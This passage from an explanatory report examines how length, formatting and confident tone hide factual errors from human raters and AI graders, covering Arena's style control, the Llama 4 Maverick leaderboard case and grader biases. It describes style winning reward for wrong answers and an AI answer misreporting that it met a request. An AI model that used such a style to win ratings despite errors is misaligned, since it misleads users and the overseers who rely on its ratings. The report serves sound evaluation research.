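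The PluriHarms figure is hard to interpret because it includes pairs in which one prompt was more harmful than the other. Three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning provide a better measure. People's scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. These comparisons are the closest the study comes to a test of style, but they cover only three pairs.

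A check of PRISM found 44 cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to exactly the same reply. Of these, 25 were judged to reflect no real opinion. For example, one person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Inconsistent raters can change the overall result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers did not test whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. Personal characteristics explained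 little of the inconsistency, so a developer probably couldn't screen for it in advance.

Checking whether raters give the same verdict on a repeated answer can miss the errors that a style hides best. Suppose two raters each flag 40% of flawed answers. The first flags at random and repeats the same verdict 52% of the time. The second always overlooks the same errors and is 100% consistent. The second rater looks more reliable, but collecting more judgements from similar raters would not correct their mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly point out that consistency checks can't identify people who always interpret a word such as "helpful" in an unintended way.

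A developer could adapt the test by showing raters the same claims twice, some weeks apart, once in a confident style and once in another. If raters flag fewer errors in the confident version, regardless of which version they saw first, tone is the likely reason. Raters who remember the first version may repeat their earlier verdict, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

### Comparing versions from different stages of training

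A developer can test whether training is making errors harder to see by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, at several stages. Each copy answers the same questions, and raters judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Wen and colleagues did this for two stages, before and after RLHF. With more checkpoints, a developer could also see whether raters miss more errors as the answers become more assertive.

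Wen and colleagues compared only the questions that every checkpoint got wrong, which leaves out the errors that training removed. A developer should therefore also count the errors that raters miss per 100 answers.

Raters can also miss more errors because the content has changed, for example because the later model's invented evidence is more convincing. To separate the effects of content and style, the developer can rewrite the later model's wrong answers in the earlier model's style, and vice versa. If raters then catch more of the later model's errors, its style was hiding them. If they miss just as many, its claims are probably harder to check.

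## What does style-controlled ranking correct, and what does it miss?

Some public rankings of AI models correct for style. They estimate how much length and formatting help an answer on average, then remove that effect from each model's score. This can stop a model from climbing the ranking just by writing longer answers. It can't undo the votes that a wrong answer won because raters didn't notice the error. If two models write in the same style, the correction doesn't change the gap between their scores, even if one is wrong far more often.

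### From votes to a ranking

The best-known of these rankings is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at UC Berkeley, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model one score for all its answers. If models A and B have scores $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, the chance that A wins is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$. Reward models use the same formula, but they score each answer separately. Arena's scores come from a logistic regression, which finds the scores that make the recorded votes most likely.

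Rankings of this kind usually multiply the scores by 400/ln(10), or about 174, and add a constant to put them on the same scale as Wu and Aji's Elo ratings. The score measures how often people prefer a model's answers, for whatever reason. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that such votes are only weak evidence of factual correctness.

### Adding style to the regression

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to separate the effect of style from that of content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, known as style control. It adds four features to the regression: an answer's length in tokens, and its numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The formula becomes:

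$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{standardised}\left(\frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}\right)$$

Here $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, such as its length, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Dividing by the sum expresses the difference as a fraction of the two answers' total. A 20-token gap gives −20/1,020, or about −0.02, if A's answer has 500 tokens and B's has 520, but −20/60, or about −0.33, if they have 20 and 40. Standardising then expresses the fraction in standard deviations.

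The regression can separate the effect of a model's strength from the effect of its answers' length because the length gap between two models varies from question to question. It estimates whether the longer answer wins more often when the gap is larger. If one model always wrote 500 tokens and its rival always wrote 300, nobody could tell whether length or content won the votes.

LMSYS reported these coefficients in 2024:

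| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

A length coefficient of 0.249 means an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning. The longer answer would win about 56% of the time if the two models were otherwise equal. The formatting coefficients shrink a lot when the regression includes length, because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

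The models in that ranking are now long out of date, but the changes show how much the correction could matter:

| Model (2024) | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Three of these models tied for sixth place before the correction because their scores were too close to separate. With both controls, they were up to 14 places apart.

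### How Arena uses style control now

Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper also uses the method in its own experiment, and lists the same four features that LMSYS chose in 2024. Arena publishes its rankings for text, images, search and documents both with and without the correction.

Search is an exception to Arena's default of correcting rankings for style. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the site's staff noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. They made the uncorrected search ranking the default while they studied the difference. For ordinary text, LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported that summer that the effects of style had been "fairly stable" over time.

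In May 2026, Arena used the same technique on two biases unrelated to style, adding a term for each to the regression. Both biases appeared in votes from ordinary chats, some of which Arena had started turning into comparisons between two models. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers in the chat.

### Sentiment and emojis

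In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added tone and the number of emojis to the list of features in the regression. An AI model sorted the tone of answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043, while emojis had almost no effect (−0.004). In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena thinks this is because some users ask for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me".

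The sentiment categories measure how cheerful an answer sounds, not how certain or accurate it is. In LMArena's neutral example, a chatbot claims to have met a request for a ten-word sentence, but the sentence has nine words. In the negative example, the chatbot concludes that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. In the very negative example, the chatbot correctly and flatly denies that anyone ever moved Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. Controlling for sentiment would therefore probably leave most of the effect of a confident tone in place.

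LMArena planned to add sentiment control to every category of its leaderboard. But the voting data it released that summer included only length and formatting counts for style control, and Huang, Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, don't mention a sentiment term.

### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417. The announcement, which the blogger Willison quotes in *llama 4*, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. In a statement that Willison (2025) also quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, said it would add the released version to the site, and updated its policies.

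Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions.

The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle with long context tasks* (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently gave longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the published comparisons. The released version did much worse, ranking below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews. A social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

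The experimental version also dropped in rank when LMArena controlled for style, sentiment and emojis, so its style probably won it some votes. The gap between the two versions doesn't show how many, because they may have differed in other ways too. None of these reports includes a count of factual errors, so the case isn't evidence that users overlooked any.

Arena now has a stricter rule for companies that want a model ranked just before its release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires them to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one they will release. If it differs, Arena removes it until it can evaluate the model again. But companies may still test several variants anonymously before a release, which lets them pick the one whose style wins the most votes.

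### Other corrections for style

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, controls for a different set of features in its own ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally shows users a second answer from another model and asks which they prefer. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The regression behind the ranking controls for differences in length, number of formatting elements and loading time.

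Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that there could be another explanation. Slower models may give better answers to some questions. For example, versions of Claude with extended thinking, which usually respond more slowly, did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts.

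Each adjustment changed the rankings of different models. Adjusting for length lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth. Adjusting for loading time lowered the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second to seventh, while adjusting for formatting raised OpenAI's o3, which often answered in plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects an AI grader's verdicts instead of people's votes. The grader compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A regression estimates how much the verdicts depend on length and predicts how often each model would beat the baseline if their answers were equally long. LMSYS later adapted this approach to the Bradley-Terry model, as Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) explain in *What Wins a Vote?*.

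AlpacaEval also measures differences in length in another way. LMSYS gives the formula as:

$$z = \tanh\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{\text{standard deviation of } (f_A - f_B)}\right)$$

If the standard deviation is 200 tokens, a 20-token difference gives a value of 0.1, whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. A difference of 1,000 tokens gives a value very close to the maximum of 1, so a difference of 2,000 gives a value that is barely higher.

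### Why hidden errors survive the correction

All these methods estimate one average effect for each feature, but a style that hides errors helps wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose users overlook errors in long answers, so that length raises a wrong answer's score by 0.2 and doesn't affect a right one's. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, the average effect of length is 0.05. Style control would subtract about 0.05 from every long answer, leaving the wrong ones 0.15 too high and the right ones 0.05 too low. On Arena's scale, these differences are about 26 and 9 points.

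The table shows the same calculation for the four effects of style compared in an earlier section, again with a quarter of the answers wrong.

| What the style does | Wrong answers gain | Right answers gain | Correction subtracts | Left on wrong answers | Left on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases raters | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowers only the hit rate | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
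| Raises the criterion | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Lowers sensitivity | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Style control works perfectly if users simply like the style, and fairly well if the style makes them reluctant to flag any answer, right or wrong. But if the style makes users less able to tell right from wrong, style control increases the advantage it gives wrong answers. Because most answers are right, such a style loses votes on average. The regression therefore estimates that the style hurts answers and adjusts every answer that has it upward, including the wrong answers it had already helped.

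In each row, the correction subtracts the same amount from right and wrong answers, so it can't change the difference between them.

In a ranking, the correction's errors can partly cancel out across a model's answers. A model that always writes long answers and is wrong a quarter of the time gets a fair score, because the 0.15 points the correction leaves on each wrong answer are balanced by the 0.05 it takes from each right one. But a model that is wrong more often than that still benefits. Suppose two models always write long answers, and one is wrong 10% of the time and the other 40%. Hidden errors add 0.02 points to the first model's average score and 0.08 to the second's, which gives the less accurate model an undeserved advantage of 0.06 points, or about 10 on Arena's scale. Style control doesn't remove this advantage when the two models compete, because their answers are equally long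 and the style term is zero.

A regression could estimate a separate effect of style on wrong answers, but someone would first have to identify the wrong answers, as the audits in the previous section did.

Giving some votes more weight than others doesn't solve the problem either. Arena gives more weight to comparisons between models that are rarely paired and removes votes from users with anomalous voting patterns, which can make the ranking fairer. But if everyone who read that Giancarlo Fabbroni designed Hearst Castle believed it, they voted as they would have if it were true, so no choice of weights could reveal the mistake.

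Style control also leaves the votes unchanged, so a developer who trains a reward model on them, as Wen and colleagues did with Chatbot Arena votes, still gets the uncorrected preferences. LMArena included length and formatting counts with the 140,000 conversations it released in 2025, so a developer could add similar style terms during training. The reward model would still learn from votes in which the voter missed an error.

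### Is style a bias or part of a good answer?

Style control relies on existing votes, not on an experiment. LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that length may correlate with quality for reasons the regression doesn't account for. For example, an answer to a reasoning problem may be longer and better because it explains each step. The regression would attribute some of that advantage to length and remove it. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting.

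The estimates also depend on which other variables the regression includes. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. When they controlled only for formatting, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 11.0% when they added length and language features such as sentence length and vocabulary variety. Removing the separate score for each model while keeping all these features raised it to 29.1%, because preferred models also tended to use more bold text.

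Estimates can differ between rounds of voting even on the same website. In Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, people compared the chatbots, and the agents used this feedback to train them further. The coefficient for length rose from 0.17 in the first round of voting to 0.39 in the second, while the one for bold text fell from 0.22 to −0.01. The two analyses included only about 800 and 1,100 votes, so chance could explain much of the change.

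Some of the preference for length probably reflects substance. In the French votes, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of being preferred among short answers, but only 6.3% among long ones. Users may want a complete answer and care less about further detail, which would explain the difference. One of the chatbots in the training experiment gave very short answers at first, with a median of 61 tokens, and came last. After its second round of training, the median was 508 tokens, and its gap to a reference model trained by NVIDIA had shrunk from 207 points to 35. These scores already control for length, so the longer answers may have contained something useful. Alternatively, the correction may not fully account for such large differences in length.

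Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven benchmarks of ability and found no sign that correcting for style improved the agreement, although one might expect it to if style were mostly a bias. For the broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation was 0.717 without correction, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after also controlling for length and language. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each difference could be due to chance. Huang, Wang and colleagues likewise found almost the same correlation between benchmark results and human ratings with style control (0.72) as without it (0.73). These results are only weak evidence against the correction, because many of the benchmarks test mathematics, science or programming, while people ask chatbots about all kinds of things.

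Readers may also have good reasons to prefer a clear layout. Users of the French site seemed to reward some formatting where it was useful. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning on programming tasks but 6.1% lower odds on writing tasks. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may want a ranking that includes the benefits of useful formatting. Someone who wants to know which model gives the best information can use the corrected ranking to avoid being distracted by formatting.

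A harder problem is that the regression controls only for measured features. Arena's four features leave out variety of vocabulary, which had a stronger association with votes in the French data than bold text did, at 16.8% higher odds per standard deviation. They also leave out assertiveness, which Hosking and colleagues found correlated strongly with quality ratings.

Arena could add the number of hedges and boosters to its style controls, but the result would be hard to interpret. Hedged answers are wrong more often than confident ones, so some of the votes they lose reflect real errors. Controlling for hedging would treat those losses as an effect of style and apply the same correction to every hedged answer, including the wrong ones.

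### What style control is good for

Style control can show how much a model's position depends on presentation. In the French analysis, the models that used the most formatting lost the most points, with a correlation of −0.98 between formatting and the change in rating. On the French site's live ranking in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, because the votes can't show which ranking is closer to the models' real quality.

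Rankings with and without style control can order two models differently, and both can be right. In the second round of Huang, Wang and colleagues' experiment, NVIDIA's reference model scored 1,134 without style control, and the chatbot that GPT-6 Astra had trained scored 1,041. With style control, they were about level, at 1,054 and 1,061. People did prefer NVIDIA's model, which won 39 and lost 18 of 65 extra comparisons between the two. The style-controlled scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

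The correction also gives developers less reason to pad their answers. Extra length may still win votes, but it should no longer improve a model's corrected score by much. A developer could still gain from features of style that the regression doesn't measure.

Someone auditing preference data could use style control to decide which answers to check first for errors that voters missed. If a model drops many places when the ranking controls for length, its longer answers are a sensible place to start. A model that keeps its position may need checking too, since a confident tone, which the regression doesn't measure, could have won it votes.

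## Do AI graders catch what human raters miss?

AI graders catch many errors that people miss, as long as they have something to check an answer against, such as a source or a clear description of the error. When they have only the answer, they tend to miss the same kinds of errors as people. Many also favour formatted text and penalise hedges, some more strongly than people do. Because developers now get many preference labels from AI models, these weaknesses can enter the data even when no human rater makes a mistake.

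### The same errors, shown to people and models

Park and colleagues also gave six AI models the explanations and pictures from their experiment on moral judgements. Three were large commercial models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and three were small models that anyone can download.

| Planted error | People flagged | The six models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% |
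| Invented detail | 66% | 50–88% |
| Missing step | 39% | 30–68% |

The best models caught more errors of every kind than people did, but both had the most trouble with missing steps, probably because a reader can see a contradiction in the text but has to notice that a step is missing. Park and colleagues did not publish the models' results by tone, so it's unclear whether a confident tone makes models miss more errors.

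Asking a model the same question again helps less than one might expect. In a smaller test with five attempts at each explanation, a model identified missing steps in 28.4% of attempts. If its misses had been random, five attempts would have found about 81% of the missing steps at least once, but they found only 42%. Park and colleagues describe the model's detection of missing steps as unstable, but it overlooked more than half of them in all five attempts, so combining the verdicts of several runs can't recover those.

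### Telling the grader what to look for

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Park and colleagues compared three versions, and their published rates give these values for missing steps:

| Instruction to the grader | Missing steps flagged | Clean explanations flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Look for three defined types of error | 79% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
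| Check especially for a missing premise | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

Defining the error types for the grader more than doubled its hit rate without adding false alarms, so it got better at telling flawed explanations from clean ones. Adding an instruction to check especially for missing premises mostly made it more likely to flag any explanation, flawed or not. Its flag rate rose by 11 percentage points on flawed explanations and 30 on clean ones. It also caught fewer contradictions and invented details than it had with the definitions alone.

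The more suspicious grader is a poor choice when errors are rare. If 10 of 100 explanations lack a step, it catches 9 of them instead of 8, but wrongly flags 45 of the 90 sound explanations instead of 18.

The grader's result with the definitions may be too favourable. Park and colleagues had an AI judge confirm each planted error and redid the edit if the judge couldn't find it, so the test was less likely to include errors that are hard for AI models to see. People never received the definitions, and they might have improved with them too. With the general question, people's $d'$ for missing steps was 0.75, higher than the grader's 0.3.

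A developer also has to know which errors to define, because a grader told about missing steps may still overlook a kind of mistake that nobody described.

### When graders care more about style than errors

A grader can detect a mistake and still prefer the answer that contains it, as GPT-4 seems to have done with long answers in Wu and Aji's experiment.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how much different faults lower an answer's score. They took one model's answers to a standard set of questions and changed one important fact in each. In other versions, they changed only the style. GPT-4o mini then compared each version with the same set of answers from another model.

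| Change to every answer | Drop in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

As with people's overall scores, the small drop for a wrong fact could mean that the grader missed the error, or that it detected the error but penalized it only slightly. Compression may also have removed useful explanation, even though the instructions were to keep every factual claim.

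Feuer and colleagues also asked four graders to judge style, correctness and three other qualities separately. Across the models they compared, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.881 with correctness. The graders may still have taken correctness into account, because the qualities overlap and a halo effect could have raised all the scores of a well-written answer. These graders are from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

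Soumik's two human annotators chose the version of an answer formatted in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text, 57% of the time. Five somewhat newer AI graders judged the same 30 pairs. Four of them chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the people at 53%. Because the people made only 60 choices, their true rate could easily be anywhere from about 44% to 69%. The grader at 73% may therefore not differ much from people, but the one at 97% almost certainly does.

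The size of such a preference also depends on the test. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measures this preference by putting a bullet point before an answer, and cautions that the result varied with the length of the text after the bullet.

AI graders differ in how they treat padding. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually preferred a padded answer to the original, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. The choice of grader can therefore determine whether training rewards padding. When the longer answer was more complete, all five graders tested chose it at least 88% of the time.

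### Graders and hedged answers

Several experiments have found that AI graders give hedged answers lower scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote confident and hedged versions of the same answers to 100 job interview questions. Seven AI models rated them on a five-point scale, giving the confident versions an average of 3.28 and the hedged ones 2.61.

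The models' stated reasons often had little to do with hedging. In a sample of their hiring decisions, they cited a lack of detail in 91% of the interviews with hedged answers and 80% of those with confident ones. None of the answers contained planted errors, so the study measures the models' preferences rather than their ability to spot errors. An interviewer might also have a legitimate reason to prefer a candidate who sounds sure.

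Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, did include wrong answers. They took 2,000 answers to trivia and general-knowledge questions, added wording that expressed doubt or confidence, and asked five AI graders whether each answer was correct. The graders also saw the right answer, so they didn't need to rely on tone. The table compares plain and hedged versions of the 1,000 answers GPT-4 wrote, 156 of which were wrong.

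| Grader | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% → 87% | 5% → 52% | 1.6 → 1.1 | 0.9 → −0.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% → 76% | 5% → 8% | 2.1 → 2.1 | 0.6 → 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 85% → 90% | 17% → 23% | 2.0 → 2.0 | −0.1 → −0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% → 89% | 14% → 12% | 2.5 → 2.4 | −0.1 → 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82% → 89% | 7% → 26% | 2.4 → 1.8 | 0.3 → −0.3 |

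Hedges made four of the five graders more likely to flag any answer as wrong, including correct ones. This was the main reason they caught more errors. GPT-4o and the smallest Llama model also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although GPT-4o showed almost no such loss on a second set of answers, written by Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

No grader caught appreciably fewer wrong answers when boosters made the wording confident, and the smallest grader caught more. As in the trivia experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the main difference was between hedged answers and all the others.

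Some of the graders' suspicion may have been reasonable. One hedge was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict grader could decide that an answer starting this way doesn't fully answer the question.

Lee and colleagues also gave 100 of the questions to people, with three people judging each version. The human judges were 87.3% accurate on both plain answers and answers with boosters, and 87.0% accurate on answers with hedges. GPT-4o's accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell much more, from about 91% to 76%, when those answers were hedged.

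Lee and colleagues reported only overall accuracy for people, so a smaller shift in how readily people flagged answers as wrong could have gone unnoticed. If a sixth of the answers were wrong, people could have flagged 10 percentage points more of the wrong answers and 2 points more of the right ones with no change in accuracy. People in that study were also given the right answer. In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people had to find the answer themselves, as most raters of preference data do, and first-person hedges did change how often they agreed with the AI.

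AI graders also penalize hedging in direct comparisons, the usual form of preference data. Lee and colleagues showed graders a right and a wrong response to the same instruction, this time without a reference answer. Hedging only the right response lowered the share of correct choices from 93% to 88% for GPT-4o and from 77% to 47% for the smallest Llama model. In another test, Llama 3 70B preferred a stronger model's answers to a weaker model's 59% of the time. That fell to 23% when Lee and colleagues added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

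More recent graders may treat hedging less harshly. *JudgeProfile* (2026) reports how well various features of an answer predict graders' preferences. Assertiveness predicted them with 64.9% accuracy and qualification, which is closer to hedging, with 64.6%. Graders tended to prefer answers with more of either feature. These are correlations, though, and good answers may state some claims firmly and qualify others.

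### Giving the grader sources

Showing a grader the source behind an answer helps more than using a better model. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three graders, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. They scored the graders on claims that people had checked against documents, averaging the share of flawed claims flagged and the share of sound claims passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

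The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. If misses and false alarms were about equally common, $d'$ rose from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Part of this gain is unavoidable, since nobody can tell whether a claim matches a document without seeing the document.

In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't give the cost, but one of them gave a price range per square foot. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. The answer sounded careful, and declining to guess would have been right if the passages had left out the price. The grader flagged the mistake when it saw the passages.

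An AI grader can add the most when sources are long, because raters usually don't have time to read them. Kumar and colleagues found that a grader given only the most relevant 11% of the text still caught 98% of the errors it caught with the full text. An irrelevant document of the same length increased the number of false complaints about each sound answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

A correct reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. It helped on questions with a single right answer, but on news summaries, placing a correct reference summary next to the article removed most of the precision gained from providing the article. Two accurate summaries can include different facts, so a grader may mistake a difference for an error.

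Kumar and colleagues did not vary style, so their results don't show whether a grader with sources still responds to it. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 600 research ideas in several ways, for example making them overconfident, adding logical flaws, or both. Four general-purpose AI models scored the ideas, once on their own and once with the titles and abstracts of 50 related papers. Each cell in the table shows the result without the papers, then with them.

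| Grader | Average effect of style on scores | Better content got a higher score | Sound plain idea beat weak polished one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.78 → 0.66 | 86% → 84% | 94% → 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.35 → 0.17 | 2% → 11% | 1% → 25% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.31 → 0.27 | 51% → 42% | 63% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 → 0.20 | 76% → 40% | 75% → 42% |

The papers reduced the effect of style for all four graders, but three of them also became worse at recognising better content. They may have given more ideas the same score. A tie counts as a failure in the last two columns, so a grader can score far below 50%. A grader that gave every idea the same score would show no effect of style, but it would be useless. Ji and colleagues found nearly this result with a model specialised in reviewing papers, and they warn against measuring style bias alone.

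Abstracts of related papers can show that an idea isn't new, but they rarely expose a flaw in its logic. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about graders that can look up the claim they are checking. No study appears to have tested a current grader with web search on answers that contain the same planted errors but differ in style.

Asking graders to think about style before scoring made little difference in the same experiment, where the average effect of style was 0.57 without this instruction and 0.58 with it. A stricter procedure may work better. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had graders write notes on each summary with supporting passages from the source, then score it using only those notes, which they could no longer change. They report that this made verdicts much less dependent on misleading labels. They also found that signs of confidence and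 extra length changed graders' explanations as well as their verdicts, even for identical summaries, so a plausible explanation doesn't prove that the grader checked anything.

### When errors get past both

A human rater and an AI grader complement each other when they miss different errors. This is most likely when the grader can use something the person can't, such as a long source that would take an hour to read. They are more likely to miss the same errors when both see only the answer, or when the error is an omission.

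Studies that directly compare human and AI graders usually report how often each makes mistakes, not whether they make mistakes on the same answers. For example, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two and, according to Tapwal and colleagues' summary, found problems with overlooked misinformation, appeals to authority and attractive formatting.

The share of errors that gets past both people and an AI grader depends on how much their misses overlap. In Park and colleagues' data, people failed to spot 61% of the missing steps, and the grader with the general instruction failed to spot 69%. If their misses were unrelated, 42% of the missing steps would get past both, but the share could be as high as 61%. With the error types defined, the grader missed only 21%, so between 0% and 21% would get past both, or 13% if the misses were unrelated. A developer who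 acted on a flag from either would also get more false alarms, about 32% instead of 16% for people alone, if the false alarms were unrelated too.

If a style affects human raters and an AI grader in the same way, adding the AI grader reduces the number of missed errors, but whether an error is missed then depends more on style. Suppose hedged and confident answers contain equal numbers of errors, and a person misses 40% of the errors in hedged answers and 80% in confident ones. The table adds three hypothetical AI graders that each miss 60% of errors on average.

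| Who checks the answers | Errors missed, hedged | Errors missed, confident | Share of missed errors that are in confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| With a grader unaffected by tone | 24% | 48% | 67% |
| With a grader that has the same weakness | 16% | 64% | 80% |
| With a grader that has the opposite weakness | 32% | 32% | 50% |

This assumes that, within each tone, the two miss errors independently. The grader with the same weakness leaves the fewest errors in hedged answers and the most in confident ones. A reward model trained on the combined labels would be trained on fewer mistakes overall, but those labels would link a confident tone more strongly with undetected errors. Lee and colleagues' results suggest this case is realistic, since most of their graders also caught more errors in hedged answers than in plain ones.

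Developers may increase the overlap between the errors that graders and people miss by choosing graders that agree with people. Soumik compared ways of improving graders partly by how often they matched human preferences, and the best combination did so 71% of the time. This measure is sensible when the goal is to match people's preferences, but a grader loses a point if it catches an error that a person overlooked and prefers the other answer. Testing graders on planted errors avoids this problem, because the correct verdict doesn't depend on what a human rater noticed.

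## What helps raters find errors despite style?

Raters get better at telling flawed answers from sound ones when they know the subject or can read good sources. Most other changes to the rating task either make raters flag more of everything, whether or not it is wrong, or make them give more weight to errors they had already noticed. AI critiques point out many errors that people miss, but people also tend to accept the AI's mistakes. All the evidence is indirect, because no experiment appears to have tested these remedies on the same errors written in different styles.

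### Checking for errors before scoring

Raters who have to look for errors before scoring an answer may give those errors more weight. This priming effect probably explains why scores in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment followed the errors more closely when raters had gone through a list of error types.

The checklist may have changed which model scored higher. People who only gave a score rated Falcon 40B slightly above MPT 30B (3.79 against 3.76 out of 5). People who checked for errors rated MPT higher (3.77 against 3.66) and flagged fewer of its outputs as irrelevant or inconsistent with the request. They flagged slightly more of MPT's outputs for factual errors, though, so factual accuracy doesn't explain the change. Differences this small could be due to chance.

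A checklist doesn't help raters who can't recognize an error. In the later experiment on tone, workers with a similar checklist caught at most 9% of the assertive outputs that contained factual errors. The checklist mostly corrects for raters' taste, and it doubled the pay for each pair of outputs from £0.30 to £0.60. Separate accuracy ratings also depend on raters recognizing errors, and they barely helped Wu and Aji's crowd workers.

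### Highlighting the error

Raters can also highlight the words they think are wrong, which forces them to decide which claim they doubt. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), raters of machine translations highlighted each error, marked how serious it was, and then scored the whole text. They agreed with one another more than raters using an older method that requires training in a detailed classification of errors, and they worked 32% faster. But their higher agreement doesn't show that they found more errors, because raters who all believe the same falsehood also agree.

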